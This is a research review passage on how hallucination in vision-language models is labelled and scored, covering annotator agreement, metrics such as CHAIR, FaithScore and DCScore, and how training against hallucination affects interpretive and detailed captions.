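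Excluding uncheckable sentences is fair to the models, but it also means that the scores don't cover those sentences. HalDec-Bench probably contained few interpretations to begin with, because each captioning model received one of five instructions at random, and four of the five told it to keep to what was clearly visible or certain, or to avoid aesthetic or emotional language.

The final labels also largely reflect the researchers' own judgement. They stopped giving work to annotators who fell short in a pilot, gave trusted annotators' votes more weight, reviewed likely hallucinations themselves and settled the ambiguous cases. When they later checked 539 sentences, they considered 97% of the labels correct. This suggests that few labels were careless mistakes, but the researchers were likely to share the standards of the process they had been through. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that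 a caption can look hallucinated to one annotator and not to another, and that it is difficult to agree on the criterion.

### Labelling with a reference answer

Annotators agree far more when they have a verified answer to compare with. *Halluscoring 2026* by Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) describes a competition on Arabic text questions. Chance-corrected agreement on whether an answer was hallucinated was between 0.94 and 0.98 in one of its two datasets, HalluScore, and 0.92 in the other, HalluTruthQA. These coefficients are calculated slightly differently from SHEEP's, but the gap in agreement is too large for that to matter much.

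In one example, the model was asked what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. According to the reference, he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945. The model answered "In the year 1945", and the annotators labelled this a hallucination, presumably because it accepts the false premise that he graduated from Cairo. Someone without the reference could easily have missed the error. Most paintings have no such reference for their meaning, so it would be surprising if annotators agreed this often about interpretations.

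Even with references, the two datasets have different rules. In HalluScore, a wrong answer given with hesitation is an error but not a hallucination, because the model didn't present it as fact. In HalluTruthQA, any false, unsupported or misleading claim makes the answer a hallucination, and the guidelines mention no exception for hesitation. Two of the competition's four subtasks combined the datasets, so a detector could have been trained on hesitant wrong answers labeled as hallucinations in one dataset but not in the other.

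### How the definition changes the labels

In October 2026, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter. For *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, they had three small models answer 300 general-knowledge questions, each of which came with one or more short reference answers. They then compared two definitions of hallucination:

- **Unsupported:** the answer contains at least one claim that the reference doesn't support.
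- **Contradicted or false:** the answer contradicts the reference, or it includes a specific factual claim that is false.

Suppose the question is what colour the sky is on a clear day, and the reference answer is "blue". The answer "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" is a hallucination under the "unsupported" definition but not under the other. If the reference answer for the capital of France is "Paris", then "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination under both definitions because the date is wrong.

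One person labelled all 900 answers using the "contradicted or false" definition and could consult outside sources. A second person independently labelled 300 of them and gave the same label to 271 (90.3%). Agreement corrected for chance was 0.81. Several AI judges then labelled the answers under each definition. The table shows the share of answers labelled as hallucinated, calculated from the published error counts.

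| Answers from | Human annotator | GPT-5.4, unsupported | GPT-5.4, contradicted or false | Claude Opus 4.7, unsupported | Claude Opus 4.7, contradicted or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 45% | 81% | 47% | 48% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 79% | 38% | 45% | 36% |
| Mistral-7B | 51% | 99% | 59% | 54% | 52% |

When GPT-5.4 was the judge, the same Mistral answers had a hallucination rate of 99% under one definition and 59% under the other. Claude Opus 4.7, also used as a judge, hardly changed its labels between the two definitions. It seems to have accepted true additions even when told to label any unsupported claim a hallucination. A written definition therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will apply it. Valjakka and colleagues don't know why the two models behaved so differently.

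The "contradicted or false" prompt was also longer and more detailed, but a separate test with GPT-5-mini showed that the definition, not the extra detail, made the difference. As expected, the judges mostly matched the human labels better when they used this definition, because the human labels followed it too. The experiment shows how strongly labels depend on the definition, but not which definition is better. Valjakka and colleagues consider the "unsupported" definition appropriate for tasks such as summarisation, where a model should keep to its source.

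The "contradicted or false" definition works well for some claims about pictures. "The lilies stand for chastity" passes because historical sources confirm it, and "the picture is about separation" passes because nothing contradicts it and it isn't a specific factual claim. But "the photographer had just divorced" also passes if it happens to be true, even though the model had no evidence for it.

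The tropical beach example shows most clearly how these rules differ. Suppose one model writes "This is a beach in Thailand", which is true, though nothing in the picture shows it. Another writes "This may be a beach in Thailand" about a similar beach in Bali. Some of the rules below were written for text, so the table assumes that the annotator can look up where each beach is.

| Rule | "This is a beach in Thailand" (true) | "This may be a beach in Thailand" (false) |
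|---|---|---|
| SHEEP's guidelines | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| SHEEP's paper, read broadly | Hallucination | Acceptable |
| HalDec-Bench | Probably "unknown", so not scored | Probably "unknown", so not scored |
| HalluScore | Acceptable | An error, but not a hallucination |
| HalluTruthQA | Acceptable | Probably a hallucination |
| "Contradicted or false" | Acceptable | Probably a hallucination, because it names the wrong country |

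A model that states lucky guesses as fact would do well under the last three rules and badly under SHEEP's. A model that hedges its wrong guesses would do best under HalluScore or the broad reading of SHEEP's paper. Differences in hallucination rates across benchmarks can therefore come from the rules as much as from the models.

### Is disagreement an error or information?

When annotators split two to one, researchers usually keep the majority's label and discard the other. That works well if there is a right answer that people sometimes miss. Suppose each annotator has an 80% chance of noticing that an answer has miscounted the dogs in a picture, and their oversights are independent. The majority of three will be right with a probability of

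0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) traces the practice of treating disagreement as a nuisance to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 published a method for estimating the true labels and each annotator's reliability together. The paper also argues against relying only on the full range of human opinion, because a system can match that range closely and still make poor decisions. A program that writes alt text eventually has to include "in Thailand", leave it out, or hedge.

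The argument for keeping the full distribution of labels starts with images that have no clear right answer. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) gives the example of an unclear animal photo that some people would call a cat and others a dog. A model trained only on the majority's answer learns to be confident about a picture that people find ambiguous. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that training on the full distribution improved accuracy, and the results suggest that it helps more when the images are more ambiguous.

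The linguist Barbara Plank calls such differences "human label variation" when they are plausible and meaningful rather than mistakes. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) adopts the term but does not assume that any given disagreement is entirely variation or entirely error.

SHROOM-Visions, the competition based on SHEEP, keeps the distribution of annotators' judgments. According to Helsinki-NLP's *Welcome to Shroom-visions*, it ranks systems partly by how closely the probability they give each character of being hallucinated matches the share of annotators who marked it. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* reports that 27 teams took part. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) prompts a model to mark each hallucinated span and predict whether one, two or all three annotators would agree.

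But three annotators give only a rough estimate of that distribution. If half of all people would mark a claim, three randomly chosen annotators would all agree a quarter of the time, so a unanimous label doesn't prove that a case is clear.

A compromise is to use majority labels only for questions on which annotators mostly agree. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) did this in *Rethinking Ground Truth* with five questions about 300 German TikTok posts. Agreement was 0.81 on whether a post was political, but only 0.38 on whether it encouraged things like thoughtful reflection, a question closer to interpretation. For questions with agreement of at least 0.667, they compared models with the majority label. For the others, they measured how far a model's average answer was from the share of annotators who said yes, using a squared error called the Brier score. If three of five annotators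 call a post intolerant and the model always does, the error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

The two larger versions of Gemma 3 performed about equally well on questions with high agreement. When judging whether posts were intolerant, the medium-sized version had an average error of 0.17 and the largest had 0.31. A test using only high-agreement questions would have missed this difference. SHEEP's presence labels would all fall below the 0.667 threshold, although its coefficient is calculated differently.

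But some disagreement in SHEEP probably comes from the instructions. If two annotators accept "likely hold yogurt" because of the hedge, and a third marks "yogurt" because the containers are closed, the dataset records a one-third probability of hallucination. Readers could mistake this for uncertainty about the image, even though all three annotators may agree completely about what it shows. A clearer rule about hedges would remove this kind of disagreement, whereas a majority vote would only hide it and keeping the distribution of labels would preserve it.

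Researchers can look for such cases in SHEEP because it includes each annotator's markings under an anonymous identifier. They could check whether the same people always mark hedged claims. They could also show annotators each other's markings and ask them to reconsider. Someone who had overlooked a third dog would probably change their label, but two people who disagreed about whether a room feels tense might both keep theirs.

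## How do automatic metrics score interpretive statements?

Annotators can discuss whether a room feels tense, but an automatic metric applies the same procedure to every answer, so its designers have to decide in advance how to handle such a claim. Researchers use automatic metrics mainly because human checking is slow and expensive. In *FAITHSCORE* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023), paid annotators took about 213 seconds to check each model answer about a photograph, while the paper's automatic metric took about four.

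### Counting objects

CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced, checks captions against a list of 80 kinds of object. The list comes from MSCOCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. A program splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars, and uses a list of synonyms to map words such as "player" to listed objects such as "person". It then compares these objects with the ones people have outlined in the photograph or mentioned in their own captions. Both sources are necessary because the outlines cover dining tables but not coffee tables, while people writing captions leave out much of what they see. The metric has two versions:

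CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences

Suppose a model describes the kitchen photograph as "a kitchen with two wine glasses, a suitcase and a refrigerator", but the picture has no refrigerator. One of the three listed objects in the caption is hallucinated, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/3 and CHAIRₛ is 1. If the model adds "The picture is about separation", CHAIRᵢ stays at 1/3 because the new sentence names no listed object. Taken literally, the CHAIRₛ formula gives a better score, 1/2, because only one of the two sentences contains a hallucinated object. Later researchers often count whole captions instead of sentences, which removes this improvement.

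An interpretation affects CHAIRᵢ only if it names an object. If a painting contains a dog, "The dog stands for fidelity" counts as a correct mention of a dog, whatever the dog stands for. In "The fallen glass suggests that a woman has just left", the metric counts the woman as a hallucinated person, although she is meant to be absent. It would also count a hallucinated horse in a caption that compares waves to horses. Even in plainer language, the official program can count the colour orange as a fruit and the "vessel" in "vessel sink" as a boat, according to *CLOSE* (2026).

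CHAIR scores also depend heavily on the wording of the request. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the model LLaVA for "a short caption", and 32.7% of its captions contained a hallucinated object. When they asked for "a brief description", the average caption grew from 64 words to 91, and the share with a hallucinated object rose to 62.7%.

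POPE replaces the caption with questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects in the picture and half about missing ones. POPE chooses the missing objects in one of three ways: at random, by how common they are in the whole dataset, or by how often they appear alongside the objects that are present. For a picture of a kitchen, the last method might well choose a refrigerator. The scores are accuracy, precision, recall (the share of objects present for which the model's answer is yes) and F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. POPE also reports the share of a model's answers that are yes, because nearly all the answers from some early models were. With randomly chosen missing objects, 96% of mPLUG-Owl's answers were yes and 53% were correct.

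A model taking this test never writes a sentence of its own, so it has no opportunity to interpret anything.

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) combines the two approaches. Annotators listed the visible objects in each of 1,004 pictures, along with absent objects that a model would be likely to hallucinate. The model receives the prompt "Describe this image", and a program extracts the nouns from its answer. The program keeps only nouns in the dataset's list of 337 objects, which removes words like "distance" and "side".

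Suppose the annotators listed a table, glasses, a suitcase, a door and a floor for the kitchen, with a refrigerator as a likely mistake. A model that mentions the table, glasses, suitcase and a refrigerator would get these scores:

| Measure | What it computes | Kitchen answer |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | Share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture | 1/4 |
| Cover | Share of the picture's listed objects that the answer mentions | 3/5 |
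| Hal | Whether the answer contains any hallucinated object, averaged over answers | 1 |
| Cog | Share of mentioned objects that are on the list of likely mistakes | 1/4 |

"Separation" is presumably not on the object list, so using that word in an interpretation would change none of these numbers. AMBER also tests attributes and relations, but only through yes/no questions, and "relation" means direct contact between two objects. A question could cover whether a glass is touching a table, but none covers what the pair of glasses suggests.

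The overall AMBER Score is the average of 1 − CHAIR and the F1 score on the yes/no questions. It leaves out Cover, so a model that correctly answered only "a glass" would get full marks for the description half. Wang and colleagues selected pictures with "clear content and well-defined objects" and discarded those that were too hard to annotate accurately. This makes the object counts more trustworthy, but it probably removed many underdetermined images.

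### Dropping the analysis

Jing and colleagues designed FaithScore for longer answers, in which models explain and speculate as well as describe. They told annotators that some content in an answer isn't hallucination even though it doesn't appear in the picture, because it consists of "reasonable analyses within the context". FaithScore therefore separates description from analysis before checking anything.

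ChatGPT first splits the answer at punctuation marks and labels each piece as descriptive or analytical. The metric discards the analytical pieces. ChatGPT then breaks the descriptive ones into atomic facts, each about a single object, relation, colour, count or other attribute. "A red velvet couch with a cat lying on it" becomes five facts: there is a couch, there is a cat, the cat is lying on the couch, the couch is red, and the couch is velvet. Finally, another model compares each fact with the image. The score is

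FaithScore = Σ wⱼ × s(eⱼ, I) / n

where eⱼ is one of the n atomic facts, I is the image, and s is 1 if the image supports the fact and 0 otherwise. The weight wⱼ allows some facts to count more, but Jing and colleagues set every weight to 1, so the score is simply the share of facts that the image supports. If the couch is really blue, the example scores 4/5.

To test the sorting step, three annotators labelled 1,382 pieces from 180 answers. Nearly half were analytical. Analytical pieces made up a small share of answers to questions that asked for a detailed description, but a majority of answers to complex questions. A FaithScore for an answer to a complex question may therefore cover only a small part of what the model wrote.

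When sorting the pieces of an answer into description and interpretation, ChatGPT agreed with the annotators' majority label 90.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for LLaMA-7B, a small open model. With about 7.7 pieces per answer, ChatGPT gets about 0.7 labels wrong per answer and LLaMA-7B about 2.3. The metric will probably count an interpretation as false if it is mislabeled as description, and it never checks descriptions that are mislabeled as interpretation.

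FaithScore can miss false claims even when it sorts descriptive from analytical text correctly. In one of Jing and colleagues' examples, "The image features a white bird" is descriptive, but "which is likely a swan" is analytical. If the bird is a goose, the error doesn't affect the score. If a model wrote of the kitchen, "The broken vase on the floor suggests a quarrel," FaithScore would discard the whole sentence as analysis without checking whether there is a vase. If there were none, CHAIR would catch the mistake, because "vase" is on its list and it checks every sentence, whatever its purpose. FaithScore could also miss the imaginary halo in *Melencolia I* if the model mentioned it only as a sign of holiness.

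The distinction between descriptive and analytical statements is also inconsistent. The sorting instructions label "The students are focused on their tasks" as descriptive, while another example in the paper labels a remark about a skateboarder's "focus and determination" as analytical. The model's phrasing may therefore affect whether the metric checks a claim about someone's concentration.

FaithScore matched human ratings better than CHAIR did (correlations of 0.48 and 0.17), probably in part because CHAIR found only 2.4 objects per answer on average, while the annotators identified 11.3 atomic facts. But the annotators also skipped analytical content and based their ratings on how many of the remaining facts were wrong, so this comparison couldn't show whether leaving out the analysis makes the score worse.

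### Keeping it and checking it

In *Painting with Words*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach because they consider non-descriptive content part of a caption's quality. Their metric, DCScore, also splits a caption into small units and labels each as descriptive or not, but GPT-4o checks every unit against the image. The final score averages two F1 scores, one for all units and one for the descriptive units alone, so an interpretation affects only half of the final score.

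DCScore can reward a good interpretation that the reference caption's writer didn't think of. If the reference has ten units and a model's caption correctly matches four, recall is 4/10. If the model adds an interpretation that GPT-4o accepts, the metric adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator, which raises recall to 5/11, or about 0.45. But GPT-4o only answers yes or no, so if it accepts "The picture is about separation", nobody can tell whether it relied on the fallen glass or on a general association between suitcases and sad endings.

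On 500 captions, DCScore correlated with human ratings at 0.66 and FaithScore at 0.19. This doesn't show that keeping interpretive statements is better, because DCScore also measures completeness, while FaithScore, as Jing and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't penalise a model for stating fewer facts.

An AI judge can also fail because it has too little information. *Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, from the ICCV 2025 computer vision conference) gives the example of a photograph of four labradoodle puppies. A model is asked how many puppies there are and answers "There are four labradoodle puppies". The judge has only a short caption that mentions four puppies on a blue rug, so it scores the answer 1 out of 5 because the caption doesn't confirm the breed. A judge with a similarly short caption of the kitchen might not know that one glass had fallen, and would have little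 basis for assessing the separation reading.

Prabhu and colleagues' test, PROVE, starts from human captions that average 136 words. A language model turns each caption into a scene graph, a network of objects with their attributes and relations. GPT-4o then writes questions, answers, and a short program that checks each answer against the graph. The researchers discarded about 28% of the questions because the program failed or returned the wrong answer, and about half of the rest for other faults, including ambiguity. That left 10,600 questions on 5,000 images.

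PROVE converts a model's answer into a graph too and computes two scores:

helpfulness = share of the facts in the correct answer that the model's answer contains

truthfulness = share of the facts in the model's answer that the caption or the image supports

The labradoodle answer gets full marks on both. The test also has some questions that require inference, such as why an aeroplane appears to be landing (its landing gear is down). But an interpretation such as "the kitchen feels desolate" would become a link between "kitchen" and "desolate". It would count as true only if the caption contained something similar, or if a model that locates described objects found a match in the image. A careful caption describing the furniture would probably not mention desolation, so mentioning a well-supported mood could lower an answer's truthfulness score.

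The truthfulness score had a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings, compared with 0.20 to 0.32 for three AI judges. The score overestimated truthfulness by 11% on average, mainly because of the comparison with the image. Without that comparison, it underestimated truthfulness by 15%, because even a long caption leaves out true details.

Prabhu and colleagues also report a trade-off between helpfulness and truthfulness. GPT-4o was more helpful than the small model LLaVA-1.5-7B (57.9 against 50.5) but slightly less truthful (85.7 against 87.3). Across all twelve models, however, the more helpful ones did not tend to be less truthful, and the correlation between the two scores was slightly positive, at 0.1.

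### No category for interpretation

Other recent systems mark the exact words that are wrong. In *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, CVPR 2026), one model finds hallucinated words, and a second reviews them and suggests corrections. Both have access to a long caption written by a person. Each error must belong to one of six types: object, attribute, number, text, relation or fact, where "fact" means a wrong name for a person, place or other entity.

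In one example, ZINA checks a description of ticket machines at a railway station. It corrects "Germany" to "Italy" but does not mark the closing claim that the scene "suggests a well-organized and modern train station". The missing mark is weak evidence that ZINA classified this impression as justified, though it may be fair, because none of the six types covers unjustified impressions. ZINA also misses many ordinary errors. Its F1 score for detection was 45.2 out of 100, well above GPT-4o's 29.4, but Wada and colleagues say that it often marks too little.

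Having more error categories doesn't necessarily help in scoring interpretive statements. *HalluScope* (2026) has twelve, including errors of logic, calculation and knowledge, but none for interpretation, so "The picture is about the pleasures of cooking" would have to count as a logical error or go unmarked.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) counts false claims as hallucinations, but not ambiguous ones. A judge lists the differences between a model's caption and a human one, then checks each against the image. Under this rule, the separation reading would not count as a hallucination, but "the photographer had just divorced" could also escape being counted, because no photograph of a kitchen can disprove it. The paper accordingly calls its count "a conservative estimate of unsupported content". It counts missing facts separately, so a model can't score well just by saying very little.

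Some metrics use rubrics, which are written scoring instructions for an AI judge. Under the rubric in *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026), the judge checks whether a caption asserts "things NOT visible in the image" and must cite visual evidence for its scores. A judge could cite both glasses and the suitcase in favour of the separation reading and still have to penalise it, because separation isn't visible. The rubric in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), a study of blind spots in AI judges, gives its top grounding score to answers "fully supported by visual evidence", which would allow a judge to accept the reading.

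The closest thing to a test of visible support is in *VisExMEM*, by Roy, Leiter and Eger (2026). Their metric splits a caption into claims, finds the relevant region of the image for each, and calculates

support = 1 / (1 + e^−(y − n))

where y and n are the average log-probabilities that the checking model gives to the answers "yes" and "no". If the two are equal, support is 0.5, and if y exceeds n by 2, it is about 0.88. The caption's score is the average over its claims. An interpretation on which the model is undecided would therefore lower the score of an otherwise accurate caption. Three descriptions at 0.95 average 0.95, but adding a reading at 0.5 brings the average down to 0.84.

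Roy and colleagues also train the checking model to rely on the evidence it cites. For a supported claim, hiding the cited region should reduce the model's confidence more than hiding a random region does. This is similar to erasing the suitcase to see whether a model still predicts a journey, and it could also work for interpretations. But the claims in *VisExMEM* concern only objects, attributes, actions, relations, counts and negation. Annotators chose "cannot judge" for only about 2% of the 8,735 claims in its test set, and the researchers left those out of the scoring. The metric's results therefore provide little evidence about how it would handle a painting's theme.

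*Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) has a related limitation. It draws boxes around the evidence for claims that an image proves or contradicts, but not for neutral claims, on the grounds that no region can settle them. The separation reading would presumably be neutral because the glasses and suitcase don't prove it, but a reader would still want to know that it rests on them.

### One answer under three rules

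Suppose a model makes six claims about the kitchen photograph. Four are descriptive, and one of these falsely places a fridge in an empty corner. The other two are interpretive, and only one has visible support. The table shows which claims count as hallucinations under three possible rules.

| Claim | Everything not visible counts | Interpretation dropped | Visible support required |
|---|---|---|---|
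| There are two wine glasses on the table | No | No | No |
| One glass is lying on its side | No | No | No |
| A suitcase stands by the door | No | No | No |
| A white fridge stands in the corner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The picture is about separation | Yes | Not scored | No |
| The picture is about the pleasures of cooking | Yes | Not scored | Yes |
| Hallucination rate | 3/6 = 50% | 1/4 = 25% | 2/6 = 33% |

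The first rule matches a literal reading of the rubric about things "not visible", and the second is FaithScore's. The third resembles the rubric about visual evidence. The differences matter most when a developer trains a model to lower its hallucination rate, because the changes that lower the rate depend on the rule.

| Change to the answer | Everything not visible counts | Interpretation dropped | Visible support required |
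|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| Remove the separation reading | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Remove the cooking reading | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| Remove both readings | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Replace the fridge claim with "The fridge in the corner suggests an ordinary home" | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| Add four vague readings, such as "The mood is quiet" | 70% | 25% | 20% |

If the metric counts everything not visible in the image as hallucination, the model scores best by removing both interpretations, and removing the good one improves its score as much as removing the bad one. If the metric ignores interpretive statements, removing either one has no effect. However, the model can then reduce its hallucination rate to zero by presenting the false claim about a fridge as part of an analysis, even though the user would still read that there is a fridge.

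Of the three rules, only the one requiring visible support rewards the model for removing the cooking interpretation and keeping the separation one. But the model can also improve its score under this rule by giving interpretations so vague that almost any quiet kitchen would support them. Similarly, the models in Padó and Thomas's study called more than half of the artworks contemplative. Adding obvious descriptions, such as "There is a table", would lower the rate under all three rules.

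The third rule also needs a judge to decide what counts as support. A lenient judge might accept the cooking reading because the picture shows a kitchen, which would lower the rate to 1/6. A strict judge might find two glasses and a suitcase too little evidence for separation, which would raise the rate to 3/6, the same as if everything not visible counted as hallucination.

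## Does pressure against hallucination suppress useful interpretation?

Researchers' choice to ignore or penalise interpretive statements affects training as well as scores, because developers also train models on these labels. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024) tested both options on one model, InstructBLIP, in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*. They collected their data in 2023 and the model is now several generations old, but their experiment addresses the question more directly than the later ones below.

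### Penalising analysis during training

The M-HalDetect dataset contains four descriptions of each of 4,000 photographs, generated by InstructBLIP. Ten annotators marked segments of these descriptions, often shorter than a sentence, with one of four labels. The examples in the table apply these labels to the kitchen photograph.

| Label | When annotators use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The objects exist and the description fits them | "There are two wine glasses" |
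| Inaccurate | An object is missing, a description is wrong, or an analysis is implausible | "A white fridge stands in the corner" |
| Analysis | The segment interprets the image or reasons about it | "The picture is about separation" |
| Unsure | The annotator can't decide, as a last resort | "One glass has a hairline crack" |

An implausible analysis counts as inaccurate, so "the picture is about the pleasures of cooking" would probably be labelled inaccurate. The segments labelled "analysis" should therefore be mostly plausible, and penalising them means penalising interpretations that annotators saw nothing wrong with.

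Preference training normally compares two complete answers and makes the better one more probable. Gunjal and colleagues trained on single segments instead. For a segment *y* that follows an image and some text *x*, they define

*r* = log(new probability of *y* given *x* / old probability of *y* given *x*)

where the old probability comes from the model before training. Training tries to reduce a loss, which is

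−log σ(0.5*r*) for a segment to encourage

−log σ(−0.5*r*) for a segment to discourage

with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). At the start *r* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Doubling the probability of an accurate segment lowers its loss to 0.53, and so does halving the probability of an inaccurate one. Ignored segments have no loss, so training doesn't push them directly in either direction.

Gunjal and colleagues trained two versions of InstructBLIP to produce more of the accurate segments and fewer of the inaccurate ones. Training ignored the analysis segments for one version and treated them as inaccurate for the other. People then labelled the models' descriptions of 50 new photographs. The score is the share of truthful words, leaving out any analysis. At temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable next piece of text, while at temperature 1 it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities.

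| Version | Truthful content, temperature 0 | Truthful content, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71% | not given |
| Analysis ignored | 83% | 75% |
| Analysis penalised | 70% | 58% |

Penalising analysis eliminated the improvement. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this happened because InstructBLIP tends to finish with a general comment, such as "Overall, the image captures the hustle and bustle of a busy city street", and then stop. If training makes that comment less probable, the model reaches its usual stopping point less often and continues describing the picture after it has no more accurate details to add. Comparing the lengths of the two versions' answers would be a simple way to check this. The extra penalties may also have weakened the training against false statements, since the model had to learn to avoid two different kinds of text from the same signal.

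With only 50 photographs, the difference between 71% and 70% is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between 83% and 70% is harder to attribute to chance. Even someone who wanted only accurate descriptions would have had a reason not to penalise interpretation in this model. But the score leaves out analysis, so we can't tell from it whether the penalised model interpreted less, or whether its remaining interpretations were good.

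Gunjal and colleagues ran into the opposite problem when they trained a separate model to score answers. Their first version had only two labels and counted analysis as accurate, and it gave analysis very high scores. They think this is because it is easier to be sure that a comment isn't a hallucination than to be sure of a factual claim. Choosing answers with this scorer would have favoured commentary over description, so pressure against hallucination can also produce more interpretation, probably of the vague kind. A scorer with a separate label for analysis had less of this bias. When they generated 64 answers per image and kept the one with the best score from this second scorer, truthful content rose to 87%.

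### Fewer mistakes and fewer objects

Pressure against hallucination could also damage an interpretation by removing details that support it, even if the interpretive sentences stay the same. If a model learns to mention only the objects it is surest of, it may leave out the fallen glass, and the separation reading then loses much of its support. This is one reason to look at informativeness, the share of an image's contents that an answer reports.

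In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six methods that adjust a model's output as it writes, without retraining it. They applied each to three models with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They use "risk suppression" to mean making fewer mistakes by committing to less.

The table shows their results for detailed captions. The first number in each cell is the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object (CHAIRₛ), and the second is recall, the percentage of the picture's listed objects that the caption mentions.

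| Method | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 / 64.7 | 46.6 / 79.6 | 50.8 / 75.7 |
| CAAC | 30.0 / 64.8 | 38.2 / 74.4 | 38.6 / 72.8 |
| CEI | 30.6 / 64.5 | 31.0 / 68.6 | 30.4 / 69.2 |
| AFTER | 25.8 / 62.9 | 39.6 / 76.5 | 30.6 / 69.4 |
| AGLA | 29.6 / 59.4 | 55.2 / 78.2 | 51.0 / 72.4 |
| VCD | 42.6 / 69.9 | 53.8 / 80.0 | 59.2 / 74.8 |
| M3ID | 40.8 / 65.2 | 56.2 / 82.2 | 69.8 / 74.0 |

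For LLaVA-NeXT, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.73, so the model also tended to mention fewer of the objects that were there in settings where it hallucinated less. The correlation for the same model was 0.70 on AMBER, which uses different photographs. Each correlation is based on only seven points, the untreated model and the six treated ones. But the correlations calculated from the table are even higher for the other two models, about 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP.

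Part of this correlation comes from VCD and M3ID, two methods that are meant to reduce hallucination but here increased it on all three models. On the two LLaVA models, they also raised recall. Fazli and colleagues kept each method's default settings, so better tuning might have helped.

CAAC and CEI, both from earlier work by some of the same researchers, reduced hallucination on LLaVA-NeXT by only about three points and left recall almost unchanged. On the other two models they reduced hallucination much more, but recall fell by 3 to 11 points, so they seem to have kept detail mainly where they removed little hallucination.

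The loss that came with each improvement also varied a lot. AFTER cut the share of LLaVA-NeXT's AMBER answers with a hallucination from 50.3% to 35.6%, while coverage of the picture's objects fell only from 61.1% to 58.7%, which many users would accept. In the caption test, AFTER lengthened LLaVA-NeXT's answers from 173 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 216, but they mentioned slightly fewer of the objects, so the loss isn't always due to shorter answers. The extra text could have been repetition, detail about colours, or interpretation, and neither metric distinguishes between them.

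Fazli and colleagues also gave the models MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions that can't easily be answered without the image. Scores on fine visual detail fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of method and model. Logical reasoning scores rose in some combinations and fell in others. Without any method, the models scored between 32% and 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and each category has only 250 questions, so changes of a few points could easily be due to chance.

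### Where the shorter captions came from

Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (August 2026) reported a similar trade-off in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, but their experiment gives a better idea of its cause. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine which earlier material, including the image, influences the next word. LLaVA-1.5 has 1,024 of them. Sandhu and colleagues looked for heads whose attention to the image dropped when the model named an object that wasn't there. They then switched these candidates off one at a time and selected the 32 that most affected hallucinated words.

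They made two changes to these heads. The first was a small amount of extra training, with a human-written caption as the preferred answer and the model's own caption containing a hallucination as the rejected one. The second made object words less probable whenever the 32 heads' attention to the image was low.

| Version | Captions with a hallucinated object | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
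| Original model | 37.0% | 61.1 |
| Attention control only | 31.0% | 62.1 |
| Extra training only | 26.5% | 27.6 |
| Both | 23.0% | 29.6 |

With both changes, recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. The model's captions also became shorter, almost entirely because of the training. The captions people had written were much shorter than the model's own, so the model learned to be brief as well as accurate. If the human captions had no closing remarks about the atmosphere, the model presumably learned to leave those out too. In that case, the style of the examples would have suppressed interpretation, and longer examples with good interpretations might avoid the problem.

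Brevity doesn't explain all of the improvement. When Sandhu and colleagues allowed up to 128 tokens, captions from the model with both changes averaged 43.7 words, and 21.5% of them had a hallucinated object. Captions from the original model, cut off at 64 tokens, averaged 49.5 words, and 28.0% had a hallucinated object. The lengths still differ, but they are close enough to suggest that the changed model made fewer mistakes for the amount it wrote.

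In a caption for one of their test pictures, which shows a kitchen, the original model correctly mentioned the refrigerator but invented an oven. The model with both changes kept the refrigerator and the sink and dropped the oven, but its caption was shorter and less fluent.

### Methods that keep the detail

Most methods show this trade-off, but it could be a fault of those methods. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called GACD that mostly avoids it. At each word, GACD estimates how strongly each part of the image and the text influences the model's choice. If the text dominates, it increases the influence of the image. Before a noun, it boosts only the parts of the image that don't belong to objects the model has already named. This addresses a common mistake in which a model, after mentioning a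 fork and a spoon, adds a beer that isn't in the image because the three often appear together.

On AMBER, GACD reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers that contained a hallucination from 36.4% to 24.3%, while coverage stayed at 51.0%. Coverage stayed the same or rose for five of the six models that Wang and colleagues tested, and fell by 2.8 points for the sixth, InstructBLIP.

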